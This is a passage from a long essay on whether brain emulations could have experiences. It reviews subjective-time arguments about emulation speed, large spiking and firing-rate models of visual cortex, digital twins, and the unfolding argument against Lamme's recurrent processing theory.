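People report after car accidents that events felt slow. One theory is that this happens when a person's thoughts run fast relative to events. Mogensen finds it hard to see why the relative speed of thoughts should by itself make a pain worse. The theory also fits fast emulations poorly, because if an emulation's environment runs as fast as its brain, its thoughts keep their usual pace relative to events and nothing feels slow. An isolated visual cortex may have no thoughts to compare with events.

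Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer the more frames it spans. A fast emulation would go through more frames per hour. Mogensen replies that a mind whose experience was continuous could also suffer, though it would have no frames to count. More frames might be worse if unconscious gaps separated them, because frames that came faster could fill the gaps. But then the pain would be worse only because it took up more clock time, and the effect has a limit. If each frame lasted 30 ms and each gap 60 ms, filling every gap would triple the pain, and no further increase in speed could add more.

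The case for subjective time seems strongest when the same life is simulated at two speeds. Mogensen imagines that probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, and that after her death people use the recordings to simulate her life. One simulation finishes within an hour and another takes decades. Both perform the same computations, and neither copy of Simone could tell which simulation she was in, so the two lives seem to contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain.

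Mogensen denies this. To call the two lives indistinguishable, we have to match moments in one with moments in the other, and matching them by subjective time assumes what the argument is meant to prove. It also isn't enough that some matching exists. If one perfectly uniform pain lasts one second and another lasts two, each moment t of the first can be paired with moment 2t of the second. The sufferer could not tell the paired moments apart, yet the longer pain is surely worse. Mogensen also responds to the point that the computations are identical. An abstract description of a computation leaves out how long each step takes, and because experiences happen in time, that omission may matter.

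The uniform pain example is less damaging than it looks, because someone who counts exchanges between neurons can agree that a two-second pain is worse than a one-second pain. In a brain running at one speed, the longer pain involves about twice as many exchanges. The fast and slow simulations of Simone, however, contain the same number of exchanges. Mogensen could still answer that counting exchanges instead of seconds assumes that the computation is what matters.

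A reader's comment on *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his own argument, objects that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the waits between steps without slowing the signals themselves. These waits may be no more important than dreamless sleep. Recurrent processing theory gives this objection some support. If experience consists in brain areas exchanging signals, and nothing passes between them while the processor waits, then the waits add no experience. The objection is weaker when an emulation is slow because its components are slow, since signals may then be moving all the time.

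In the summary of his article, Mogensen gives a 10 to 30% probability that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in a way that matters morally. Jason Schukraft, whose research for Rethink Priorities prompted the article, had put it at 70%. Recurrent processing theory can't settle the disagreement because it concerns when a system has an experience, not how to add up experiences over time.

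The choice of measure affects how researchers should run an emulation that might suffer. If suffering is measured in clock time, a minute of painful model time lasts 32 minutes at the speed of the Fugaku run but under 3 seconds at the speed of the Graphcore run, so slow runs are worse. If it is measured in model time, the minute is equally bad at any speed, and the danger is leaving a fast emulation running. Operators who are unsure can satisfy both views by simulating no more model time than the experiment needs and running it as fast as they can.

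## Which cortical models already include feedback between areas?

Several research groups have built spiking models with dozens of cortical areas, in which higher areas send spikes back to lower ones after plausible delays. To reproduce what happens when a monkey looks at the textured square, a model must also receive an image, pass it up the hierarchy and use the returning signals to separate figure from background. None of the large models described here does this. The groups have mostly run them without any image and compared the results with recordings from brains at rest.

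### Thirty-two areas of monkey visual cortex

*A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) presents the most thorough model of feedback among visual areas. It covers 32 vision-related areas in one hemisphere of macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and about 24 billion synapses. The model uses a common type of neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a single voltage, which incoming spikes raise or lower. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

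The model represents each area as a patch of one square millimetre with the natural density of neurons and synapses. Each patch has excitatory and inhibitory neurons in each of four layers, with layers 2 and 3 merged and layer 1 left out. The wiring between areas comes from tracer experiments, including counts of labelled cells in the upper and deep layers, like the counts Markov's team made. Where data were missing, the modellers estimated the number of connections from the distance between areas. They also used distance to set the delays, assuming that signals travel at 3.5 metres per second, so the longest delay is about 25 ms.

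Tracers don't show how strong the synapses between areas are, so the modellers tried different strengths. When these synapses were as strong as those within an area, the areas hardly affected one another. Making them 1.9 times as strong, and doubling that where they contact inhibitory neurons, produced slow bursts of activity that spread across the network. At a factor of 2 or more, most neurons eventually began firing at unrealistically high rates. The modellers therefore chose a feedback strength that gives plausible resting activity.

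At 1.9, activity in the model's V1 matched recordings from 140 neurons in a monkey that was not being shown anything. The pattern of correlations between areas also resembled brain scans of six monkeys at rest, and it matched them better than the wiring alone did (a correlation of 0.44 versus 0.34). Bursts of activity tended to start in parietal areas and reach the early visual areas later, which is the feedback direction. Schmidt and colleagues compare this to activity during visual imagery and sleep. The tendency was modest: 196 of 496 pairs of areas went against the overall order, compared with about 230 when the researchers shuffled the data.

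All these recordings came from lightly anaesthetised monkeys. The scans used isoflurane, which abolished figure-ground modulation in Lamme's experiment, though perhaps at a different dose. Matching such activity is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave like the visual cortex of an awake animal looking at something.

The model also couldn't do much with a picture. The modellers connected neurons at random within each population, so no V1 neuron prefers a particular slant or responds to a particular part of the image. The patch of V1 is only about 1.1 mm across, while Lamme estimates that figure-ground signals have to travel about 20 mm. Random spikes replace horizontal connections from outside the patch and input from the rest of the brain, and they supply about 35% of each neuron's input. An experimenter could send a burst of extra spikes into layer 4 of V1 and might see activity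 travel up the hierarchy and return, but there would be no scene for the feedback to organise.

The feedback is also simplified. Layer 4 receives substantial feedback because the modellers assigned some of the feedback synapses in the upper layers to dendrites that layer 4 cells extend there. A point neuron has no distant branches, so these synapses affect the cell as directly as any others. Every synaptic current decays with a time constant of 0.5 ms, and its size does not depend on the neuron's voltage. The model therefore lacks the slow currents and magnesium block of NMDA receptors, and its feedback adds to activity instead of multiplying it.

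How much this matters depends on the version of Lamme's theory. In the most literal version, feedback from later stages of processing to earlier ones is enough for visual experience, and this model arguably has that feedback. The model has no visual experience under the version that requires perceptual organisation, however realistic its resting activity.

### Models of the human brain

*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to humans. The model covers all 34 areas of one hemisphere on a standard map of the cortex, with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses. Like the monkey model, it uses layered patches of one square millimetre and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and its areas had little effect on one another until the researchers strengthened the synapses between them. The strengthened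 version reproduced some features of human spike recordings and resting brain scans.

The human model is less informative about visual feedback. Researchers can't inject tracers into living people, so the model's wiring between areas comes from diffusion imaging, which detects fibre bundles from the movement of water along them. This method can show that a bundle links two areas but not which way signals travel, so modellers need other evidence to identify the feedback connections. The map also has no separate V2, the area that supplies most of the feedback to V1.

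Other groups have simulated far more neurons with fewer connections each. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a spiking model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. Each neuron has roughly 560 synapses on average, compared with about 12,300 in Pronold's model. Pronold and colleagues object that reducing the number of synapses this much probably changes the activity. They also object that the larger model gives every area the same average number of incoming synapses and simplifies the layers.

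The larger model was adjusted to match brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds. A 20 ms loop between two visual areas could run 40 times between scans, so a good fit is almost no evidence that feedback arrives at the right time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a similar platform that does include separate AMPA and NMDA currents. These make the feedback mechanism more realistic, but the wiring still comes from brain imaging.

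*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent model, which ran on a Chinese supercomputer and has 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The researchers divided the cortex into 18,432 small volumes and used diffusion imaging to set how likely neurons in one volume are to contact neurons in another. They drew the strength and delay of each synapse at random. To save memory, the program can recreate synapses from a random seed whenever a neuron fires, instead of storing them. This works only because the synapses never change and none has to match a particular synapse in a real brain.

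Feng and colleagues designed the simulation to reproduce resting activity in healthy and epileptic brains. They present spikes from 5,638 neurons in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The healthy version fires more steadily than the epileptic one, as intended, but this comparison doesn't test vision or the effects of feedback. The simulation is impressive computationally, but it doesn't bring us any closer to emulating visual feedback than the much smaller monkey model does.

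### Mouse V1 and the whole mouse cortex

One large model responds to pictures but lacks the higher areas. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle published a model of mouse V1 with 230,924 neurons. *Building a model of the brain* (2021) explains that the model specifies how likely each type of neuron in each layer is to connect to every other type. A simulated part of the thalamus turns any image or film into spikes and sends them to V1.

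The model comes in two versions with the same neurons, positions and connections. One uses only point neurons. In the other, according to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, the neurons within 400 micrometres of the centre have separate compartments for their dendrites, and point neurons surround them out to 845 micrometres. Running both versions on the same film would show whether the dendritic compartments change V1's response.

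In this model, a stimulus therefore produces a feedforward response, followed by recurrent processing among V1 neurons. The lesion experiments in monkeys suggest that this might be enough for edge detection but not for filling-in.

A modeller could supply the missing feedback from outside the model, for example by playing back spikes recorded from a higher area in a real mouse. The simulated V1 might then respond just as V1 does in the animal. But the recorded spikes would arrive in the same order whatever the simulated V1 did, so it would receive feedback input without being part of a loop. In the simple model with a lower area L and a higher area H, this replaces the rule H(t+1) = G(L(t)) with a fixed list of values for H. That would not count as recurrence between areas under any of the three readings of Lamme's theory.

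The simulation of the whole mouse cortex that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025 includes the higher areas. According to the University of Electro-Communications, it has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and uses data from the Allen Institute's atlases of cell types and connections. GeekWire reports that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. In principle, this lets feedback act on the tip of an apical dendrite while feedforward input acts near the cell body.

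The wiring is much less detailed than the neurons. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex*, which describes another model that uses the Allen Institute's connection data, points out that nobody has a cell-by-cell wiring diagram of the whole mouse brain. The existing data show how strongly one region projects to another, but not whether feedback reaches the V1 neurons that respond to a particular figure. The travelling-wave modellers also thought they had too little information to estimate the delays of long-range axons, though reviewers of the study replied that others had already estimated them from the lengths of the fibres.

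The Fugaku simulation shows the cortex in its resting state. Anton Arkhipov told GeekWire that it lacks plasticity, a detailed representation of sensory input, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as acetylcholine that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. He also warned that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring between areas | Input |
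|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex, 2018 | 4.13 million | Tracers, with estimates for missing data | Random spikes |
| Mouse V1, 2020 | 230,924 | None, as it has only one cortical area | Images, through a simulated thalamus |
| Human hemisphere, 2024 | 3.47 million | Diffusion imaging | Random spikes |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Almost 10 million | Atlas of connections between regions | No detailed sensory input |
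| Human brain, CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | Diffusion imaging | Random spikes |

Some simpler models come closer to the right sequence of events. In Klatzmann's model of 40 macaque areas, an input to V1 sets off a wave of activity and then feedback, but the input is a pulse rather than a picture. *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (2026) starts from the task instead of the anatomy, and uses a model of how to divide an image into parts to explain activity in early visual areas. Combining this approach with the anatomy of the macaque model would be a sensible next step towards an emulation that organises its visual input.

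### Models trained to predict recordings

The models in the table start from anatomy. Their builders set the wiring and the properties of the neurons, then run the model and check whether its activity looks right. To make a data-driven "digital twin", researchers instead record how a brain responds to many stimuli and train an artificial neural network to predict those responses. The network's internal connections can take any form that makes the predictions accurate.

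*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes the most relevant example, a network trained to predict how excitatory neurons in the MICrONS Consortium's mouse responded to natural videos. As the title suggests, the network also predicts responses to kinds of stimuli that were not in its training data.

The network doesn't contain the mouse's feedback connections. It computes a set of visual features from the video and learns, for each recorded neuron, which position in the image to use and how much weight to give each feature. The modelled neurons don't send signals to each other. Any loops the network uses to compute these features are not the loops between V1 and the higher areas.

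The two-area loop from the discussion of delays shows how a model can match a response without the wiring that produced it. In that example, area 1 receives its own activity back from area 2 after 20 ms, at 40% strength. If I(t) is the input from the eyes, then:

A1(t) = I(t) + 0.4 · A1(t − 20)

Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives a second way to calculate the same activity:

A1(t) = I(t) + 0.4 · I(t − 20) + 0.16 · I(t − 40) + …

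The second formula uses only present and past input. For a steady input of 1, it gives 1, then 1.4, then 1.56, the same values as the loop. A digital twin trained on recordings from area 1 could learn this formula and predict the late rise in activity perfectly without containing an area 2. The difference would appear only if someone silenced area 2 in the brain, because the twin would still predict the late rise.

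The recordings also limit what a twin can learn about timing. The MICrONS team used calcium imaging, which detects neural activity through slow changes in fluorescence. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this method often captures 1 to 30 images per second. Even at 30, each image covers about 33 ms, roughly the interval between a V1 neuron's first response and the start of figure-ground modulation in monkeys. Such data can blur the feedforward sweep and the first feedback together.

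The MICrONS twin is still useful to someone building an emulation because researchers also have the wiring of the mouse whose responses it predicts. They can use the twin to work out what each neuron responds to, then look up which neurons it contacts. Combining the two could supply rules for connecting individual cells, which the anatomical models lack.

No such wiring diagram exists for the human brain. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain (*New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain*, The Transmitter, 2026). The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years. It will use functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Magnetoencephalography can follow events over milliseconds, so it might detect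 the late activity that Lamme associates with experience. But neither method can show which neurons send signals to which. The Transmitter also reports doubts about whether the project is useful or feasible even for its own purposes.

A digital twin of this kind is a simulation, not an emulation, by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. It might still have some recurrence of its own, but neither this classification nor the accuracy of its predictions would settle whether that recurrence could produce experience.

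### What data are missing?

Zanichelli and colleagues propose that a brain emulation must, at minimum, include nearly all the brain's neurons and a variety of cell types, follow an accurate map of the synapses, use point neurons or more detailed ones, and represent time finely enough for individual spikes. The macaque model meets the last two requirements, but it contains only about 0.5% of the neurons in the visual areas of one hemisphere. CerebroSim has enough neurons for a human brain but no map of their synapses. The Fugaku model has detailed neurons, and nearly as many as a mouse cortex, but it also lacks a synapse map and doesn't include the rest of the brain.

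Researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. For studying feedback, a sample's position matters as much as its size, because a map of one area contains the ends of feedback axons but not the cells they come from. The MICrONS Consortium's mouse sample is especially valuable because its reconstructed neurons include axons that run between visual areas.

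A complete wiring diagram would still leave much of the feedback unspecified. Electron microscopy reveals little about which receptors a synapse contains, so it can't show how much feedback acts through NMDA receptors. Recordings could help estimate such properties, but very few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passive recordings often fit several different settings of a model, as the two formulas for area 1 illustrate. They recommend stimulating or silencing chosen neurons and measuring how the others respond. For a cortical emulation, the most informative experiment of this kind would be to silence feedback axons while an animal looks at figures and backgrounds.

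Emulation of the fruit fly is much further along. Researchers have mapped all the connections among its roughly 140,000 neurons, and models based on the map predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish within three to eight years, and that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. A fly has no cortex, so an emulated fly could have plenty of recurrent processing but no counterpart to V1 or its six layers. The evidence for Lamme's theory comes almost entirely from mammals, so it would be a poor guide to which of the fly's loops matter.

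## Could a firing-rate model qualify?

The large anatomical models compute spikes but have no scene to organise, while several much smaller models organise scenes using only average firing rates. If a firing-rate model can satisfy recurrent processing theory, an emulation could leave out individual spikes and would need much less computation.

### From spikes to rates

Take a group of N neurons in V1 that all respond to the same slant in the same patch of the image. If they fire n spikes between them in a short interval Δt, the group's rate is:

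A = n / (N · Δt)

For example, 500 neurons that fire 100 spikes in 10 ms have a rate of 20 spikes per second each. A spiking model would calculate the voltage of all 500. A rate model uses one equation for the whole group:

τ · dA/dt = −A + F(I)

Here I is the group's total input, which is the sum of the rates of all the groups that project to it, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, plus any signal from outside the network. F(I) is the rate the neurons would eventually reach with that input, and τ is the time constant. If F(I) jumps from 0 to 20 and τ is 10 ms, the rate climbs to 12.6 after 10 ms and 17.3 after 20 ms. The two-area loop that illustrated the effect of delays was this kind of model.

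The equation assumes that a group's next firing rate depends only on present rates and inputs, not on which neurons fired. This is Sandberg and Bostrom's scale separation, applied to groups of neurons. The assumption works best when the group is large, its neurons fire almost independently, and the input changes slowly.

Slow input matters because neurons reset after each spike. When the input jumps, many neurons reach their threshold, fire and recover together, so the group's activity overshoots and swings up and down before it settles. *Mind the Last Spike* (Schwalger and Chizhov, 2019) explains that the standard equation gives the right final rate if the modeller chooses F correctly, but does not reproduce these swings.

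The size of the group matters because chance variation is proportionally smaller in larger groups. If neurons fire independently and at random, their combined spike count varies by about the square root of the count.

| Neurons in the group, each firing 20 spikes per second | Expected spikes in 10 ms | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 32% |
| 500 | 100 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 5% |

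Real groups fall in this range. Schwalger and Chizhov cite estimates of roughly 50 to 2,000 neurons of each type, excitatory or inhibitory, per layer in one column of the mouse cortex that processes whisker touch. If a figure raised firing by 30%, a group of 50 neurons would produce three extra spikes in 10 ms, about as many as random variation might add. The standard equation leaves out this variation, so the figure would stand out more clearly in the model than in a brain.

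Correlations make the activity of a large group of neurons as variable as that of a smaller independent group. If each pair of neurons has a correlation of c, then N neurons vary as much as N / (1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 2,000 neurons vary as much as 95 independent ones. The standard equation also can't represent changes in the correlations themselves, such as the reduction in shared fluctuations that Herrero's team observed when monkeys paid attention.

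Some of these losses could affect what the network does. Chance fluctuations can tip a network from one stable state into another, which may be part of why an ambiguous picture seems to switch between two interpretations. Modellers can restore much of what is lost without simulating individual neurons. Schwalger and Chizhov review a method that tracks how many neurons in a group last fired 1 ms ago, 2 ms ago and so on. It reproduces the swings after a sudden input, and an extended version adds the right amount of chance variation for the size of the group. But no average can recover which neuron fired at which moment.

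### Loops, delays, layers and slow synapses

Leaving out spikes doesn't mean leaving out the other features of feedback. Let R be the rate of a group in V1, D its drive from the stimulus and H the rate of a group in a higher area:

τ · dR/dt = −R + F(D · (1 + βS))

τs · dS/dt = −S + H(t − d)

Feedback from the higher area arrives after a conduction delay d and builds up a slow synaptic current S, which decays with time constant τs. S multiplies the stimulus drive instead of adding to it, as in the simple rule for NMDA receptors. If H in turn depends on R, the two groups form a loop. A modeler can write separate equations for each layer and cell type.

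The multiplying rule is only an approximation, because the magnesium block depends on each neuron's voltage. Suppose half the neurons in a group are at −70 mV and half are at −20 mV. On average, 28% of their NMDA channels are free of magnesium, but applying the formula to the group's average voltage of −45 mV gives 18%. The error is smaller when the neurons are in similar states.

In 2016, Mejias and colleagues built a layered rate model of macaque cortex, using anatomical data for the connections between areas. Its entry in a public code database, *Large-scale laminar model of macaque cortex (Mejias et al 2016)*, lists its neurons as abstract and rate-based. The model still produces gamma rhythms of 30 to 70 cycles per second linked to feedforward signals, and slower rhythms of 8 to 15 cycles per second linked to feedback. It matched recordings only when most of the feedback ended in the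 deep layers. Rate models can therefore produce rhythms in the overall activity of a group of neurons, though they can't show which neurons fire in step.

### Rate models that separate figures from backgrounds

*Figure-ground segregation in a recurrent network architecture* (Roelfsema et al., 2002) describes a model of how the brain separates a textured figure from its background. One set of connections detects boundaries, and another set, in different layers of the network, groups similar regions. Activity in the model rises first at the boundaries and later across the whole figure, as Lamme found in monkeys. The model also reproduces the pattern seen in animals with damage to the visual cortex.

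Other models deal with border ownership, meaning which side of an edge the object is on. The neurons that signal it are like those Zhu studied in V1, but most are in V2 and V4. Lamme co-authored one such model, *Boundary assignment in a recurrent network architecture* (2007), which includes areas near the top of the visual hierarchy. Larger figures activate higher levels of the model, and these levels determine which side owns the edge.

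*A recurrent neural model for proto-object based contour integration and figure-ground segregation* (Hu and Niebur, 2017) describes a model of V1, V2 and V4 in which each unit represents a small population of neurons with similar preferences. V4 units respond to lines that form a contour or enclose an object, and their feedback multiplies the responses of the V1 and V2 units that activated them. In one test, seven short bars formed a line among randomly slanted bars. Hu and Niebur measured how well V1 activity distinguished the line from random bars using d′, the difference between the average responses relative to their spread. Cutting the feedback from V4 lowered d′ in V1 from 6.08 to 3.77. Feedback therefore contributes substantially, although horizontal connections within V1 can detect the line without it.

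The model also differs from monkey cortex. Its d′ values are much higher than the monkeys', which Hu and Niebur attribute to the lack of noise in its neurons. Its border-ownership signal appears almost at once instead of after about 20 ms, because the model omits delays between areas. Although the model finds the object, it doesn't reproduce filling-in. When the input is a textured square, activity rises at the edges but falls in the middle, whereas in Lamme's monkeys it rose across the whole surface.

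A later version, described in *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* (Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur, 2019), works on photographs, running ten rounds of feedforward and feedback signals on each one. The model has fewer than ten adjustable settings and needs no training, yet it assigned edges to objects about as well as recent computer-vision programs. Its signals also resembled those of V2 neurons in monkeys viewing natural scenes.

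Wagatsuma and Sakai (2017), in *Modeling the Time-Course of Responses for the Border Ownership Selectivity*, looked at how long the border-ownership signal lasts. In monkeys, the signal reverses quickly if the object moves to the other side of the edge, but fades slowly over the next second if an ambiguous edge replaces the object. The model also responded faster to the reversal, but its signal disappeared within about 120 ms of the change to an ambiguous edge.

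The model lacks cortical layers, detailed delays and direct feedback to V2. Wagatsuma and Sakai suggest that it also needs the slow currents of NMDA receptors, and perhaps spiking neurons. But slow currents don't require spikes. If a group of neurons excites itself through a loop of strength g, its activity decays with a time constant of τs / (1 − g), where τs is the time constant of the synaptic current. If τs is 100 ms and g is 0.9, the activity's time constant is one second. Klatzmann and colleagues include NMDA currents in a population model, so the missing second is a reason to add slow synapses before adding spikes.

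### How many neurons can one unit replace?

A unit in a firing-rate model can represent a single neuron, a small column of similar neurons or an entire cortical area. Whether the model can organise a scene depends mainly on this choice.

Suppose V1 consists of 100 columns, and the textured square covers 16 of them. Columns on the background fire at 10 spikes per second and columns on the square fire at 13. A model with one unit per column has 16 raised values that mark the position and shape of the square. A model with one unit for all of V1 has only the average:

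(16 · 13 + 84 · 10) / 100 = 10.48

The average stays at 10.48 if the square moves to another corner or becomes a cross of the same size. It would also be 10.48 if there were no figure and higher contrast made every column fire slightly more. Feedback can't fix this because the model has only one V1 unit, so feedback can only raise or lower the response to the whole image, not to the square's lines alone.

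V1 in Klatzmann's model responds more strongly to a stronger input, but it could not distinguish a square from a circle. Adding layers, as Mejias and colleagues did, gives each area more units, but each unit still averages over the whole image.

Columns avoid the problem only if the neurons in each one have the same preferences. Suppose an object can lie to the left or right of a vertical edge. When it is on the left, neurons that prefer the left fire at 14 spikes per second and neurons that prefer the right fire at 10. When it is on the right, the rates swap. A unit that averaged both kinds of neuron would have a rate of 12 either way. Hu and Niebur therefore use two opposing units for each edge. Their V1 has 64 by 64 positions and four orientations, or 16,384 combinations, compared with three populations in Klatzmann's V1.

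Using one unit for each neuron would preserve every neuron's own connections, which could matter because feedback in mice selectively connects similar neurons. But it wouldn't necessarily be more realistic. A neuron that fires at random 20 times per second on average has a 67% chance of staying silent during a 20 ms loop, while its unit would send a smooth signal worth 0.4 spikes every time. That signal describes the average of many similar neurons, or of one neuron over many trials, better than it describes a single neuron on a single trial.

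### Would it have experiences?

On the functional reading, the case for a column-level model is strong. The model can send information from later stages back to earlier ones and use that information to group lines that belong together. This would give it both indicators that Butlin and colleagues derived from Lamme's theory. If replacing spikes with rates leaves that computation intact, the functional reading gives no reason to think experience would disappear.

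The argument may apply too widely, however. Hu and Niebur's model ran in MATLAB, a common program for numerical work, and it already uses feedback to assign edges to objects. Someone who thinks a column-level emulation would have experiences must explain why this model didn't. One answer that doesn't depend on spikes is that seeing requires the richer kind of organisation, which also combines colour, depth and motion. The 2017 model handles only lines, and the 2019 version uses colour only to help find the edges.

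All the evidence for the theory comes from brains with spiking neurons, but the central evidence consists of firing rates. Figure-ground modulation is a difference in rates, so a rate model can reproduce it directly. Spikes also aren't enough to satisfy the theory. A three-layer spiking network has separated textured figures from their background without feedback or horizontal connections, and Lamme's theory would class everything it does as unconscious. Still, the brain experiments never removed spikes while preserving rates, so they can't show that spikes are irrelevant. A researcher could test whether spikes matter to perceptual organisation by shifting the spikes in a spiking model by a few milliseconds, keeping the rates the same, and checking whether the model still finds the figure.

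The feedforward sweep is a more serious difficulty. A neuron fires only about once before the next area responds, so the order of the first spikes may carry information that an average over 50 ms would lose. The standard rate equation is also least accurate during the sweep, when input changes fastest. Lamme considers the sweep unconscious, but it supplies the signals that the loops then organise, so a distorted sweep could lead the loops to group the wrong lines.

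A rate model needn't average over 50 ms. If one column starts to respond 5 ms before another, a model with 0.1 ms steps can represent the difference. It loses only differences in timing among neurons in the same column. Whether the loops use those differences is an empirical question, but existing rate models suggest that simple figures don't require them. If experience depends on precise synchrony between neurons, as some theories hold, that would be a separate reason to keep spikes. Some researchers have proposed that synchrony marks which features belong to the same object, but Hu and Niebur describe the evidence as controversial.

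A rate model on an ordinary computer might fail the causal-structure reading because its loops aren't physical, but a spiking model on the same computer would have the same problem. Analogue circuits could implement either model with physical loops, so the objection is more about the hardware than about the choice between rates and spikes.

A firing-rate model with only one or a few units per area doesn't qualify on any version of the theory that requires perceptual organisation. It could qualify only on the most literal version.

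A column-level model could qualify on the functional reading if its loops organised scenes as the cortex does, but none of the models described here yet combines filling-in, realistic delays, slow synapses and the organisation of complex objects. A column-level model is less likely to qualify on the weaker biological reading, because it represents the average effect of receptors and not what happens at particular synapses.

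A model with one unit per neuron would have at least as strong a claim to qualify as a column-level model, but builders would have little reason to make one. Its units would have to send their rates at every time step, whereas a spiking neuron sends a signal only when it fires. A builder who already has the wiring of individual neurons might as well compute their spikes. Schwalger and Chizhov suggest simulating the circuit of interest in full detail and using population models for its surroundings. An emulation could do this by computing spikes in V1 and the areas that send it feedback, where spikes are most likely to matter to Lamme's theory, and using rates for the rest of the brain.

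## Does an unrolled emulation lose its feedback?

Spiking models and firing-rate models apply the same rules at every time step, using the results of one step to calculate the next. Engineers can get the same results by unrolling the network, which means building a separate copy of it for each time step and sending signals only from earlier copies to later ones. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes unrolling as an ordinary technique for training recurrent networks. An unrolled emulation would give the same outputs as the original, but no signal in it would return to the part it came from.

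### The unfolding argument

Unrolling is one way of unfolding a network, that is, replacing it with a loop-free network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The argument that Doerig and colleagues make against causal-structure theories goes as follows:

1. Scientific evidence about consciousness comes from physical measurements that rely on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
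3. If two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some internal activity is a sign of consciousness, because they are trying to find out which activity produces it.
5. Therefore, no experiment can show that a recurrent network has experiences and its feedforward equivalent does not.

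A feedforward network could give the same reports as a person who sees the textured square. If Lamme accepts that the network sees the square, recurrence isn't necessary for experience and his theory is false. If he denies it, no experiment could prove him wrong, and the only reason to agree with him would be a prior belief in his theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like his are either false or outside science. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that the problem arises because the physical process such a theory holds responsible for consciousness need not go with any particular behaviour.

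Doerig and colleagues also imagine surgeons replacing the recurrent sound-processing areas of a man's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant receives the same spikes as the original tissue and sends out the same spikes. The rest of his brain can't detect any difference, so he still says the drizzle is music to his ears. A theorist who thinks hearing requires local loops would have to say the man no longer hears it.

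The premise that every recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent rests on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function arbitrarily closely. The theorems don't guarantee that the feedforward network will be small or go through the same steps. In practice, feedforward networks sometimes perform about as well as recurrent ones. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, a deep feedforward network recognised partly hidden objects nearly as well as the best recurrent one. Performance depended largely on how many successive transformations a network applied to the image, whether through extra layers or repetition. But two networks can be similarly accurate and still give different outputs for the same image, so this result doesn't show that they are equivalent.

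### Unrolling the two-area loop

The two-area loop from the discussion of delays is easy to unroll exactly. Signals take 10 ms each way, so a builder who uses one copy of the two areas for each 10 ms step needs 30 copies, or 60 units, to cover 300 ms. In each copy, area 1 receives its feedback from area 2 in the previous copy. Area 1's activity is 1 in the first copy, 1.4 in the third and 1.56 in the fifth, the same as in the loop at 0, 20 and 40 ms.

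Large models need far more copies. Unrolling one second of activity at 0.1 ms a step takes 10,000 copies. The spiking model of macaque visual cortex has about 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, so unrolling one second of its activity would take about 40 billion units and 240 trillion connections. Delays would become jumps between copies, so a feedback signal that takes 1.5 ms would skip ahead 15 copies.

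*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a network the size of the human brain over even hundreds of milliseconds could take "supra-astronomical resources". Unrolling step by step takes fewer resources than that, because the number of copies of the network grows only in proportion to the length of the run. At 0.1 ms a step, 300 ms of activity in 86 billion neurons would take about 260 trillion units, which is far too many to be practical but not an astronomical number.

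An hour of the macaque model would take 36 million copies and about 144 trillion units. The builder must also fix the run's length in advance. *Consciousness*, an article on integrated information theory, notes that the equivalence holds only for computations with a maximum number of steps. Similarly, *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) notes that a feedforward chain can hold a trace of its input only for as many steps as it has stages, while activity that lasts indefinitely requires recurrence. An emulation meant to run indefinitely therefore has no complete unrolled equivalent. This doesn't defeat the unfolding argument, because every experiment ends and a long enough circuit could cover its full length.

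The builder could extend the run by connecting the last copy back to the first, but this would create a physical loop. During the first 300 ms, no signal would have travelled along the new connection, so the activity would be the same with or without it. Lamme's theory is about the signals that areas exchange, so the unused connection shouldn't make a difference. It could matter under integrated information theory, since *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows that a system that is doing nothing may still have experiences.

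### Must the evidence come from reports?

Critics of the argument deny that all evidence about consciousness has to come from reports. If an awake person looks attentively at a bright, unmasked picture, we can be confident without asking her that she sees it, because we know we would see it in her place and her brain is similar to ours. Researchers can start from clear cases like this, find out what the brain is doing, and test their findings by disturbing that activity. A researcher could even apply a magnetic pulse to her own visual cortex and notice whether her experience changed. None of this requires assuming that recurrence produces consciousness.

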